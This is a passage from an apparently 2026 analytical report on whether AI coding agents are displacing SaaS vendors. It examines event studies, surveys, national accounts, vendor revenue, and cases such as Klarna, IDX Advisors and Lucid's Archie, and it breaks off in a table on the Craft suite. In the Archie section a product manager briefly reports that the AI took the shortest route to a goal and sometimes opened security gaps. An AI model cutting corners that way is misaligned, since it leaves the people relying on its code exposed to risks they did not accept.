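Newspapers explain a fall by whatever happened just before it. An event study tries to do better by estimating how a share normally moves with a benchmark, usually the whole market, and measuring how far it departs from that pattern around a piece of news. For company i on day t, the abnormal return is

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

where R is the return on the share, Rₘ is the return on the benchmark, and α and β come from earlier, ordinary trading days. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days gives the effect attributed to the news.

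Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, applied this method to 31 companies around three dates connected with Anthropic. The February date followed publicity about using Anthropic's coding agent to modernise programs in COBOL, a 1959 language that many banks still depend on. Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing such systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use them. The other seven, which are software and infrastructure companies, serve as a comparison. The table gives the average abnormal return from the day before each date to the day after.

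| Event in 2026 | Service vendors | Financial users | Software comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27: webinar on coding agents for IT services | −2.2% | −1.0% | 0 |
| February 24: market reaction to the COBOL publicity | −6.4% | −2.6% | 0 |
| March 5: report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% | 0 |

The February result makes sense for the service vendors, because they sell labour that an agent might replace. It is harder to explain for the banks, whose shares also did worse than expected even though cheaper modernisation should save them money. In March only the financial companies did worse than expected, and Gong suggests that investors may have turned their attention to the trouble of reorganising around old systems.

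The study has a worse problem as evidence about displacement, because its benchmark is the average of the seven comparison companies, which include Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe and Intuit. The zeros in the last column therefore result from the method, and would have appeared even if the news had cut all seven share prices by 10 percent. Trading in these companies around February 24 was almost as unusually heavy as in the service vendors, so investors were probably reassessing them too.

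The dates also raise doubts. Gong reports results for a shorter period, the two days starting on February 24, in which the service vendors lost only 0.9 percent and the financial companies gained 0.3 percent. Nearly all of the fall therefore happened on February 23. CNBC covered the COBOL story that day, but it was also the first trading day after Citrini's scenario appeared. The scenario named card companies, including American Express, as likely victims of AI agents, and American Express is in Gong's sample. The study can't separate the two causes because it covers so few companies, and many of their share prices move together on any given day. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

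A much larger study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), measures how closely each company's shares moved with growth in AI use. It tracks that growth weekly from January 2024 to April 2026, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. In the five days around the release of a leading model, the shares most sensitive to this growth beat the least sensitive by 1.7 percent. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9 percent, which was only weakly significant.

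Model releases therefore seem to lead investors to move money from some companies to others, in a direction they had partly settled on beforehand. But the companies come from every industry, and retailers are among the most positively exposed, so the result isn't evidence about software vendors in particular. OpenRouter also handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use, and programmers are overrepresented among its users.

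Some evidence suggests that such price movements contain real information. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) finds that companies whose shares move with the growth of AI agents later write more about agents in their official filings. But a company may mention agents because it sells, uses or fears them, so the finding confirms only that investors can tell which companies agents will affect, not which ones will lose.

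A study of displacement would need a benchmark from outside software. It would also need to group vendors by traits relevant to displacement, such as whether they charge by the seat or hold a system of record, and to cover many model releases instead of three dates in one winter when investors were nervous.

### Other reasons for the same falls

Interest rates explain the movements in software shares in 2026 poorly. They are often blamed when expensive shares fall, since higher rates raise the return that investors require. But on September 23, software shares rose while yields on long-term US government bonds were at their highest in nearly two decades, according to *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (Moadel, 2026). One day is weak evidence, but it came a week before the end of the sector's best quarter in six years. The winter fall in software shares wasn't part of a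 general fall in share prices either. BNN Bloomberg (2026) found that the S&P 500 was little changed between late October and early February, while energy, materials and industrial shares rose by at least 10 percent.

Worries about who will pay for AI better explain the falls in part of the sector. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centres, fell the most in BNN Bloomberg's figures, by nearly 50 percent between October 29 and February 5. *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread* (Moadel, 2026) reported that similar worries took about 5 percent off Palantir and ServiceNow and 4 percent off Salesforce on October 16. Investors with these worries sell software shares because the AI boom may run out of money, whereas those who fear displacement sell because AI may work too well.

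The two fears affected different shares on November 5. Democrats had won both houses of Congress after a campaign in which candidates from both parties attacked data centres, and investors sold anything that depended on the AI boom. According to *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%* (Moadel, 2026), Palantir and Okta fell about 10 percent, while software companies whose shares had already fallen on fears of AI barely moved. The S&P 500 was down more than 3 percent at the time, so the second group did better than the market. One would expect this if their prices already included a discount for the risk of displacement by AI.

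Single days are usually harder to interpret. Baystreet.ca blamed the fall of November 17 on Anthropic's stock-market listing that week. Silverman, in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, mentioned it alongside reports of job cuts and a security breach. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Salesforce (CRM) Stock Falls 6.1% Today* (2026) noted that Microsoft had announced a partnership with Salesforce at 1:10 p.m. New York time. The announcement cannot have started the fall, because the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026) that Salesforce was already down 5.7 percent before 10 a.m., with the IGV fund at its lowest in more than three months. The other explanations remain possible, alone or together.

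### Was the fear mistaken or early?

By autumn, many commentators had concluded that investors had been wrong. Sunil reports that analysts now considered the feared collapse of SaaS, nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", overblown. Henriques (2026) called it a "misguided panic" in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, a column with the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld.

Cybersecurity is the best evidence for this view. In April, investors treated security vendors as victims of AI, like other software companies, and sold their shares without working out what AI would do to demand for their products. *AI Disruption Jitters Return* (markettradersdaily, 2026) listed Okta and CrowdStrike beside Adobe and Salesforce in its account of one day's selling. Later in the year, investors came to expect that companies using powerful AI would need more protection. *Salesforce earnings will give a status check*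 (MarketWatch, 2026) quoted an analyst who said the sector had gone from being "threatened" to a "critical requirement for AI adoption". Even after the fall of November 5, Okta's shares had almost doubled since January and CrowdStrike's were up 86 percent.

Security companies helped lift the index to its October high, so its recovery does not mean that investors had stopped worrying about the rest of the sector, such as sales databases. ServiceNow's loss of almost 43 percent by late November suggests that they were still worried.

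Higher profit forecasts explain only part of the rebound. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's profit growth in 2026 from 13.8 to 20.6 percent, which makes expected profits about 6 percent higher. The index had to rise by at least 35 percent from its April low to regain its late-January level. Most of that rise must therefore have come from investors changing their minds about later years or about risk, and they could be as mistaken now as they were in February.

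Alternatively, the fear may have been early. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told reporters that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional vendors. Software contracts support this reading, since a customer who signed for three years in January 2026 isn't due to renew until 2029.

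Someone whose forecast never comes true can keep saying it was just early, so Mulberry's willingness to name a date is useful. But eight months of healthy results could not settle the matter. If the April price reflected a 30 percent chance of long decline, as in the example, investors should still have expected a good summer most of the time.

### Between the price and the product

Share prices are most informative when compared with one another. By April the SaaS index had lost almost 40 percent and the broader fund 27 percent, so investors thought subscription vendors were more exposed than software companies in general. By the end of the year they were also distinguishing between Salesforce and the security vendors, which they had not done in the spring.

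Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated the revenue needed to justify the prices investors paid for stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026. The two companies would need a combined $2.79 trillion a year after ten years, or $733 billion on much more generous assumptions about profits and discounting. Worldwide spending on SaaS in 2025 was about $318 billion, less than half of the lower figure. Even taking all of it would not be enough, so investors who believe these valuations must be counting on growth in software spending or on money that now goes to wages, drugs and other things.

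Each of these prices is for a whole company rather than a single product. Oracle's share price reflects its business renting out computers as well as its software, and a small, privately owned vendor has no public share price. A vendor's shares could also fall by the same amount whether it cut its prices by a third or lost a third of its customers.

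## What buyers and vendors report

Surveys, national accounts, installation counts and vendors' results are the most direct evidence in the debate because they concern purchases that customers have already made or turned down, whereas share prices reflect investors' guesses about purchases years from now. But the four sources cover different buyers and count different things.

### Companies that decided not to buy

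In an online survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had turned down one or more "software products or features" because coding agents let it build the same thing in-house (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The survey ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and covered 1,719 people in 97 countries. About 36 percent of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted people's answers by their country's share of world GDP.

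McKinsey asked this question only of respondents whose organisations already used AI regularly, about 89 percent of the sample. If none of the other organisations had made such a decision, the share of all organisations would be about 28 percent. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44 percent were top executives and 28 percent were other executives or senior managers. These senior respondents probably know about large purchases but may not know whether a tool that one team built is still in use.

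The answers varied by industry, from 41 percent in technology and 39 percent in healthcare to 19 percent in insurance and 17 percent in the public and social sector. The healthcare figure is weak evidence against Klotz's advice to keep buying software in regulated fields, because only 47 respondents came from healthcare. Even in a random sample of that size, chance alone could move the figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The figure may also be consistent with the advice, since a hospital that builds its own staff rota software may still buy its patient records system.

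The 32 percent figure's main weakness is that it counts organisations rather than purchases. Suppose 100 companies each consider 20 software purchases a year, and 32 of them turn down one because they can build it themselves. Vendors lose 32 of 2,000 possible sales, or 1.6 percent. If the same 32 companies turn down ten each, vendors lose 16 percent. The survey result would be 32 percent in both cases. The words "or features" widen the range of possible losses further, because a company that declines a $5 add-on but keeps the main product also counts.

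Another result suggests that many of these decisions were small. Only about two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, meaning it was past trials, so a good number of the organisations that turned down a purchase must have still been experimenting. A company can sensibly give up a minor reporting tool on the strength of an experiment, but not a payroll system.

Among the 92 respondents whose organisations gained most from AI, nearly half said they had decided against a software purchase, compared with 31 percent of the others. This could mean that organisations benefit from building their own software, or that those with good engineers are good at both building software and using AI. McKinsey, which sells advice on using AI, gives no earlier figure for this question, so the survey can't show whether such decisions are becoming more common.

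A second survey of organisations found something similar. EY (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, polled at least 500 American decision-makers at senior vice president level or above and reported in July that many were developing custom software in-house. It also found that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of running the models.

### Developers who replaced a vendor

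Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a yearly survey of people who build software. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Respondents were self-selected, since anyone who writes code could take part. The invitation, *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open (for human developers only)!* (2026), asked readers to spread the word. The site recruited respondents to earlier editions through its own pages, blog posts, email lists, adverts and social media, according to the OECD's note *Stack Overflow Survey*.

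Malo and colleagues used this survey's answers from 13,338 people who build software in-house. Asked what the software was for, 77.3 percent said small scripts and 63.0 percent said internal tools for their team. Only 18.6 percent, or about 2,500 people, said they were replacing paid vendors. The question was about the purpose of in-house software, so some of these replacements may have nothing to do with AI.

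Of the respondents who gave their employer's size, 27 percent worked alone or with fewer than 20 people. The survey counts a freelancer who stops paying for a $10 app the same as a developer at a bank who replaces a contract worth millions. It may also miss the heaviest users of agents, who have little reason to visit the site any more. New questions there fell from about 113,000 a month in 2022 to 986 in September 2026, although the decline began well before ChatGPT.

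Most respondents who use AI in development do not use it on live systems. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent use it to generate code in areas they know and 61 percent to find faults, but only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Hosting and upkeep made up about half the cost of building in the earlier comparison of building and buying, so by that measure most of these developers do not yet use AI for the most expensive part of the work.

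McKinsey's 32 percent and Stack Overflow's 18.6 percent aren't directly comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that more companies talk about replacing vendors than do it. McKinsey's respondents described a purchase that never happened, while Stack Overflow's described replacing a vendor. Both count as displacement, but a company can do either without the other. The surveys also use different units, companies and developers. If 100 companies had ten in-house developers each, and two developers at each of 32 companies built a tool their company would otherwise have bought, 32 percent of companies would report building instead of buying, but only 6.4 percent of developers would.

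### What the national accounts can miss

If many American companies were moving from buying software to building it, the change might appear in the national accounts. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) divides business investment in software into three types: packaged programs, custom programs that a contractor writes for one client, and programs that companies write for themselves. Malo and colleagues calculated the shares for packaged and self-built software, and the remainder is custom.

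| Share of US software investment | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Custom, from contractors | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Built in-house | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Packaged software gained 3.3 percentage points, about four-fifths of which came from contractors and only 0.7 points from in-house work. The figures are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that customers are starting to build their own software.

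The in-house figure is the least reliable of the three for this purpose, because the BEA values such software by what companies pay their developers. Suppose a company employs ten developers at $150,000 each. With coding agents, they build three times as many programs as before, and the company cancels $200,000 of subscriptions. The BEA still values its in-house software at $1.5 million. If the company then cuts its developers to eight, the recorded value falls to $1.2 million, even though the company is building far more software than it used to. A tool that an accountant writes with an agent adds nothing to the figure, since the company doesn't pay accountants to develop software.

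A shift from buying software to building it could therefore lower the in-house share or leave it flat. Cancelled subscriptions should reduce the packaged share, but that share also rises when vendors raise prices or sell AI features. In addition, national accountants generally count spending as investment only if it buys something that lasts more than a year, so they may record some SaaS contracts as running costs instead. The series ends in 2025, the year coding agents arrived. It provides decent evidence that no large shift had happened by then, but almost none about 2026.

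The contractors' loss fits some other figures that Malo and colleagues collected. Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, had 21.9 percent fewer active buyers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and its marketplace revenue fell 15.5 percent. Its managers partly blamed AI for lower demand for the work that is easiest to automate. At Upwork, a larger rival, active clients fell 4.1 percent. Both companies sell much besides programming, such as design and translation, so these figures are only weak evidence of lower demand for programmers. But clients who used to hire freelancers to write small programs can use AI instead, as customers of software vendors can, and they have fewer reasons to hesitate because they have no finished product to give up.

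### Installations of Postman, Notion and Bruno

Counts of installed programs are more recent than the national accounts. Homebrew, a tool that lets Mac users install programs by typing a command, publishes installation counts for each program. Malo and colleagues used these counts to follow several commercial products. Yearly installations of Postman, which developers use to test the connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Those of Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, rose from 6,140 to 60,782. AppFlowy, an open-source alternative to Notion, had only 2.4 percent as many installations as Notion.

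Bruno, an open-source alternative to Postman, did much better, growing from almost nothing to 75,820 installations, or 54 percent of Postman's number. Postman's installations more than doubled over the period, yet its share of the two programs' combined total fell from nearly all to about 65 percent. A product's installation count can therefore keep growing while a free rival takes many of the users it would otherwise have won, so that count alone doesn't show the loss.

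Bruno is weak evidence about AI, though. Its developers started it before ChatGPT came out, and nobody has shown that agents had much to do with its success. It looks more like the open-source competition that vendors have faced for decades. The counts also cover only Homebrew users who share their data, mostly technical people, and they measure installations rather than paid seats. Postman and Notion both have free versions, and one person can install both Postman and Bruno.

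### How much of vendors' growth is demand

The established vendors publish audited revenue, which is more reliable than survey answers. The table shows five large vendors' results for the latest full financial year each had reported by early December 2026. One of them, Workday, sells personnel and accounting software. The last column shows what each vendor had disclosed about its AI products by the end of that year, or by the middle of it for Microsoft.

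| Vendor | Year to | Revenue growth | Contract value kept | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | January 2026 | 10% | about 92% | Agentforce, about $0.8 billion a year |
| ServiceNow | December 2025 | 21% | 98% | Now Assist, over $0.6 billion a year |
| Workday | January 2026 | 13% | over 95% | – |
| Adobe | November 2025 | 11% | not published | "AI-first" products, over $0.25 billion a year |
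| Microsoft | June 2026 | 18% | not published | 15 million paid Copilot seats |

None of these companies was shrinking, and the three that publish a retention figure were keeping nearly all their customers' business. Employment at American software publishers has also fallen little. It was 652,900 in August 2026, less than 2 percent below its November 2022 peak, according to Malo and colleagues.

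Vendors define retention differently, so their figures are less reassuring than they look. Salesforce counts a customer that cuts its seats as a partial loss. ServiceNow's renewal rate generally falls only when customers leave, and a customer that renews for less still counts as retained unless it gives up most of its contract. Suppose a vendor that uses ServiceNow's definition has 100 customers who all pay the same amount. Two leave, and the other 98 each cut a fifth of their seats. The vendor reports a renewal rate of 98 percent, while revenue from these customers falls by almost 22 percent. A high renewal rate alone could not have ruled out such a fall at ServiceNow, but its revenue was growing quickly, so nothing like this had happened there.

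Revenue growth also has several causes, and acquisitions are the easiest to separate out. Salesforce's revenue was $11.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 13 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Informatica, the data company it bought in November 2025, contributed $470 million of this. Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 8 percent, compared with about 6.5 percent in the previous quarter.

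Investors sold Salesforce shares heavily after the company forecast growth of only 8 to 10 percent for the quarter to January, down from 13 percent. But Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier, so the acquisition will no longer add much to the growth rate. This accounts for most of the apparent slowdown, and it is not evidence that customers are leaving.

More acquisitions will complicate later figures. In June, Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, the customer-service company formerly called Intercom, which charges for each resolved query. If outcome pricing takes revenue from per-seat subscriptions in customer service, Salesforce will own one of the companies that gains. Its total revenue would then hold up partly because it had bought a competitor. That would protect shareholders, but it would be weak evidence that customers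 still want the older product. ServiceNow also agreed in December 2025 to buy the security company Armis for $7.75 billion.

Salesforce's contracted revenue is growing more slowly for later years than for the next twelve months, which is a small warning sign. At the end of October, customers had signed for $33.6 billion of revenue due within twelve months, 14 percent more than a year earlier, and for $65.3 billion in total, 10 percent more (Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026)). The remaining $31.7 billion or so, due more than a year ahead, grew by only 5 or 6 percent. Customers might be avoiding long commitments because they expect better or cheaper options soon. But they might also be worried about the economy, or fewer long contracts may have come up for renewal, so a single quarter can't support much of a conclusion.

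### Seats, prices and AI products

Removing acquisitions still leaves growth in the number of users mixed up with growth in what each user pays. If the number of seats grows by a fraction s and revenue per seat by u, revenue grows by g, where

1 + g = (1 + s)(1 + u)

Few vendors publish enough to separate growth in seats from growth in revenue per seat, but Microsoft does for its main business subscriptions. In January 2026 it told investors that Microsoft 365 had more than 450 million paid business seats, 6 percent more than a year earlier. It also reported that cloud revenue from those subscriptions had grown 14 percent after adjusting for exchange rates. Revenue per seat had therefore grown about 7.5 percent (1.14/1.06 − 1). More than half of the revenue growth came from charging more per user, through higher prices, more expensive plans and Copilot.

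The number of seats was still increasing, which counts against the idea that AI had already reduced the number of office workers who need software. However, most of the new seats were in small businesses and among frontline workers such as shop staff, who use cheaper plans. Office seats at large companies could therefore have fallen even as the total rose.

The other vendors don't publish comparable seat counts, but their list prices also rose. Salesforce raised the prices of its two main editions by an average of 6 percent in August 2025. In June 2025, Adobe replaced its full set of design programs, which cost $59.99 a month in North America, with a $69.99 version that included more AI. Microsoft raised the price of a common plan for large companies from $36 to $39 in July 2026. Existing customers pay the higher prices as their contracts come up for renewal, and large ones negotiate. A customer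 who accepts a price rise evidently can't yet threaten convincingly to build a replacement. But price rises can keep revenue growing for a few years while the number of users stagnates, as they once did for the owners of ageing mainframe products.

Workday's revenue depends more on customers' staffing than most software vendors' does, because it charges largely by how many people a customer employs. In May 2024 it told investors that customers were committing to lower headcounts at renewal than it had expected. Coding agents were still almost a year away, and many companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. If Workday made the same statement today, people would probably blame AI.

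Revenue from AI products should help measure absorption, but vendors choose which products to count. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) puts the combined annual revenue of Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, and Data 360 at nearly $3.9 billion. Data 360 brings together a company's customer data, which is useful for AI but also for ordinary marketing. In February 2026, Salesforce reported an earlier version of this total as $2.9 billion, of which about $1.1 billion came from Informatica and about $800 million from Agentforce. Agentforce therefore made up about 2 percent of the company's revenue.

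Adobe's figures show an even larger difference between definitions. In September 2025 it reported more than $5 billion a year of "AI-influenced" revenue, which includes established products with AI features added. Revenue from products built around AI was just over $250 million. The larger figure might include payments from a designer who has subscribed to Photoshop since 2013 and never uses its AI. Microsoft's 15 million Copilot seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year at the original list price of $30 a month, but large customers get discounts. Those seats were about 3 percent of the business seats that Microsoft could sell Copilot to.

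Even on generous definitions, revenue from these products was too small to explain most of the vendors' growth or to offset a large loss of seats. Seats had not visibly declined, so absorption in the full sense, in which AI revenue makes up for declining seats, had not yet been tested.

Absorption also depends on what the agents cost to run. Salesforce's AI agents and features carried out 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter to October, according to EconoTimes, yet its operating margin rose from 21.3 to 22.8 percent. If computing costs reduced profits, savings elsewhere more than covered them. Xinhua reports that free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell 33 percent to $1.5 billion. Cash flow varies a lot between quarters with the timing of customers' payments, so the margin is the better guide.

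### Whose budget pays for AI

AI companies sell to many of the same buyers. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, reported annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI's had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, much of it from individual ChatGPT subscribers. Together, these figures were equal to about 11 percent of global SaaS spending in 2025, and both companies' revenue has probably grown a lot since.

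Adding Anthropic's revenue to the vendors' AI revenue would count some of it twice. When a customer pays a software vendor for an agent that runs on Claude, the vendor passes part of the payment on to Anthropic. That part of Anthropic's revenue depends on vendors keeping their customers, so if anything it is a sign of absorption.

The rest could come from money that companies used to spend on software, from wages, or from a larger total budget. Knowing which department pays isn't enough to identify the source. Suppose a company spends $1 million from its IT budget on agents. It cancels $200,000 of subscriptions, saves $500,000 by not replacing staff who leave, and accepts $300,000 less profit. The IT department's accounts would show a shift towards AI within technology spending, although only a fifth of the money used to go to software vendors.

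In McKinsey's survey, Tinkoff and colleagues report, 28 percent of respondents said AI took more than 10 percent of their organisation's budget for information and communication technology, and 60 percent expected their organisation to spend more on AI over the next year. Among respondents at organisations using AI, only 14 percent said it had contributed to a reduction in staff in the past year, while two-thirds reported little or no change. Now 39 percent expect reductions, but 32 percent expected them a year earlier, more than twice the share that went on to report them.

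By the middle of 2026, most companies had not visibly cut spending on wages to pay for AI, and the large vendors' growth suggests that they had not cut software budgets either. Most of their AI spending was probably additional. The totals could hide two exceptions. Companies may have hired fewer people than they would have without AI, which respondents might not describe as a reduction. Small vendors, most of which publish no accounts, may also have lost sales while Microsoft and ServiceNow grew.

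Companies can't keep finding extra money for AI indefinitely, and one in five respondents already said that its running costs were limiting its use at their organisation. Michael Chui, a McKinsey researcher, says the price of processing a given amount of text has fallen, but companies process so much more of it that their bills go up. A company with a rising AI bill can limit its use of agents, cut staff or cut software subscriptions. EY's finding that leaders are rethinking AI because of its costs suggests that some will limit agents first. If they cut subscriptions instead, vendors would lose revenue to AI even though no one had built a replacement for their software, and a survey only about building replacements would not record that loss.

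### Tests for 2028, 2031 and 2036

Because today's evidence is mixed, Malo and colleagues propose what to check at three later dates. By 2028, comparable surveys should show whether more than 18.6 percent of in-house builders say they are replacing paid vendors. By 2031, the vendors most exposed to customers building their own software should be under more pressure on seats, prices, packaging or revenue than less exposed vendors and the market as a whole. For 2036, they include an extreme hypothesis that paid application software will almost disappear, though they do not predict this. Malo and colleagues would consider the strong form of their warning wrong if agents keep improving while direct measures of replacement stay flat through all three dates.

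The 2028 test is easy to carry out but could give the wrong answer. It measures the share of builders who replace a vendor, and the number of builders grows as code gets cheaper to produce. If most of the newcomers write small scripts, the builders replacing a vendor could go from 186 of 1,000 in 2026 to 450 of 3,000 in 2028. The number of replacements would more than double, but the share would fall from 18.6 to 15 percent. The share could rise just because different people answered the survey. A flat result would also be weak evidence because, on the faster of the researchers' two projections, agents don't reach 80 percent success on tasks that take a person a month until September 2028, and on the slower one until August 2030.

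The 2028 test would also not detect absorption. A company might replace its screen recorder with a home-made one and spend the savings on AI agents from Salesforce. The survey would count the screen recorder's vendor as replaced, even though established software companies as a group had lost nothing. Malo and colleagues do ask that buyers say whether they built a tool or gave the task to a general assistant, which would at least separate two of the routes to displacement.

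The comparison proposed for 2031 is much better because it can remove influences that affect all vendors. If revenue grows 2 percent a year at exposed vendors and 9 percent at less exposed ones, a recession or a rise in interest rates is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Researchers would have to choose the two groups in advance, for example by putting makers of simple single-purpose tools in one and makers of certified payroll systems in the other. Otherwise they could call a vendor "exposed" because it had done badly.

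But three of the four signs for 2031 would also appear under absorption. A vendor that successfully moves its customers from paying per seat to paying for agents' work will sell fewer seats, at different prices, in different packages. Only revenue separates the two outcomes, and acquisitions and price rises can inflate it. The test would work better if it tracked the same customers' total payments minus the cost of running models, as suggested earlier, and also excluded acquired companies. Vendors have these figures but rarely publish them.

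The 2036 hypothesis is so extreme that its failure would show little about whether AI had displaced conventional software. If customers had stopped paying for half of today's application software by then, most people would say that AI had displaced a great deal, but "near-total disappearance" would still be false. A lower threshold, such as a fall of a quarter in what customers pay for the functions they bought in 2026, would be a more useful test for both sides.

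## Individual cases of replacement and survival

Surveys can count the companies that built software instead of buying it, but it takes individual cases to show what a company gave up, what it used instead and how well that worked. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later.

### Klarna, Salesforce and Workday

In August 2024, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on an earnings call that the company had "shut down Salesforce" and would drop Workday next. According to ITPro's *How is he doing this?*, he said Klarna was consolidating its SaaS providers and credited the company's own use of AI. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, publicly wondered how Klarna was managing it. Many people took the announcement to mean that AI had replaced two large systems of record.

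About six months later, Siemiatkowski corrected them. "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM" (a large language model), he wrote, adding that storing customer data in one "would have its limitations". The Next Web's *SaaS is not dead. You are just being sold the funeral* (2026) and CX Today report that Klarna had moved to Deel, another SaaS vendor, for personnel software, and to various SaaS tools for customer records. Klarna itself built an assistant called Kiki, which runs on a database from the software company Neo4j.

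| Function | Before | Afterwards | Built or bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel and payroll | Workday and Deel | Deel | Bought |
| Customer records | Salesforce | Other SaaS tools | Bought |
| Finding company information | Many separate systems | Kiki | Built, using suppliers' database and AI models |
| Office messaging | Slack | Slack | Bought, from Salesforce |

Klarna's information sat in many separate programs, a problem that none of its products had solved. The Stack describes how Klarna dealt with this by using language models to build Kiki around Neo4j's graph database, so that employees could ask questions in ordinary language. A graph database stores records together with the links between them, such as which team an employee belongs to and which projects that team runs.

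Neo4j advertises its database by citing figures from Klarna, which says that 85 percent of its employees use Kiki and that it has dropped more than 1,200 SaaS systems. That is about three times as many as a typical large American company uses, according to figures Benedict Evans cites. The count therefore probably includes many small or barely used tools, and it doesn't show how much money the vendors lost.

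AI may not have been Klarna's reason for leaving Salesforce. *Build vs Buy*, from the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, cites a 2022 transcript from Freshworks, a Salesforce competitor, as a sign that Klarna had decided to leave about two years before the announcement, when ChatGPT did not yet exist. The newsletter also notes that Klarna was already using Deel for payroll and most personnel work, so it had little left to replace at Workday. Klarna was preparing to go public at the time, and a reputation as a leader in AI could have raised its valuation.

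Salesforce lost Klarna, a well-known customer for its main product, but mostly to other vendors. Kiki is better evidence of displacement, because employees now use this in-house program to get information they used to look up in purchased software. However, ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski did not expect other companies to follow Klarna's example. In April 2026, The Next Web reported that Klarna was still paying for SaaS and for OpenAI's models.

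### A small firm that cancelled its subscriptions

IDX Advisors, an asset manager in Arizona with about ten employees, is a much clearer case of a company replacing commercial software with its own. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, reports that in 2025 the firm dropped analysis and forecasting programs from Morningstar and FactSet and used Claude Code to write alternatives that run on its own data. Its founder, Ben McMillan, says the change saves $150,000 a year.

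That is about $15,000 per employee a year, or $1,250 a month, 50 times the price per user in the earlier comparison of building and buying. Large companies have more seats to save on, but IDX's software was so expensive that building a replacement could still save money.

The saving is the founder's own figure and may leave out upkeep. If an employee who costs the firm $150,000 a year spends a third of their time maintaining the new programs, the saving falls by $50,000, to $100,000. Part of the saving may come from doing without the vendors' data, which is a large part of what financial information companies sell. Forrester expects vendors with exclusive data to be relatively safe, but such data protects them less from a customer who can manage with its own.

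### Archie, a tool that Lucid decided not to buy

Lucid Software, which makes diagramming programs, built an assistant called Archie for its sales team. Archie combines sales records, data on how customers use Lucid's products, and marketing material, then suggests what a salesperson should raise at a meeting. Berger Cabral (2026) interviewed Ben Nelson, the product manager behind Archie, in *Build vs. buy in the age of AI*.

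Nelson first looked at products from Gong, MadKudu and ZoomInfo. He estimated that they provided only 50 to 60 percent of what Lucid wanted, mainly because Lucid couldn't tailor them enough to its own data. His rule of thumb is to buy if a product covers 80 percent of a company's needs and to consider building if none reaches 60. Each vendor lost a possible sale rather than an existing subscription.

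During a trial with 30 people, the team noticed that it was spending "hundreds of dollars a week" on AI models. If that means $200 to $900 a week, it works out at about $29 to $130 per user per month, which is as much as many business products cost per seat. A company can therefore avoid a subscription and still pay a similar amount for each user. Lucid had not yet tried to reduce the cost, however, and Nelson then spent time comparing cheaper models.

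Checking the code was also harder than writing it. Lucid's data specialists had reviewed the first database queries, which are instructions for finding and combining records. As the team asked for more features, the AI expanded the queries from about 50 lines to nearly 5,000. Nelson said that if people hadn't stepped in, there would have been "zero accuracy, zero confidence". He also warned that the AI takes the shortest route to a goal, which sometimes opens a security gap.

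One product manager can build a prototype, but for a version that a whole company can rely on, Berger Cabral lists a project team of at least eight people, two dedicated engineering teams, and audits by data and security staff. Eight people working full-time at $150,000 each would alone cost $1.2 million a year, enough to buy 1,000 software seats at $100 a month each. Such project teams are usually temporary and their members have other work, so the real cost is probably far lower, but still likely many times that of the prototype.

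Nelson called maintenance "the biggest unknown". When asked what the program would be like after a year and 50 additions, he said that Lucid had no idea and was taking the risk. He still thinks Archie was worth building for the sales it could bring in. The interview appeared in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

### The Craft suite

Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, the company ArtCraft published the code of 12 free programs meant to compete with well-known products from Adobe, Microsoft, Autodesk and Avid. Malo and colleagues counted 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public work. At least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI tool, most often Claude Opus 5.5. Instructions in each program's files told AI agents to work on their own and consult a human only about licences, publishing, or passwords and other secrets.

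The project rated each program's readiness for real work, and the median rating was about 50 percent. The table shows the ratings for half of the suite.

| Program | Aimed at | Lines of code | Contributors | Readiness, by its own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 225 | 45% |
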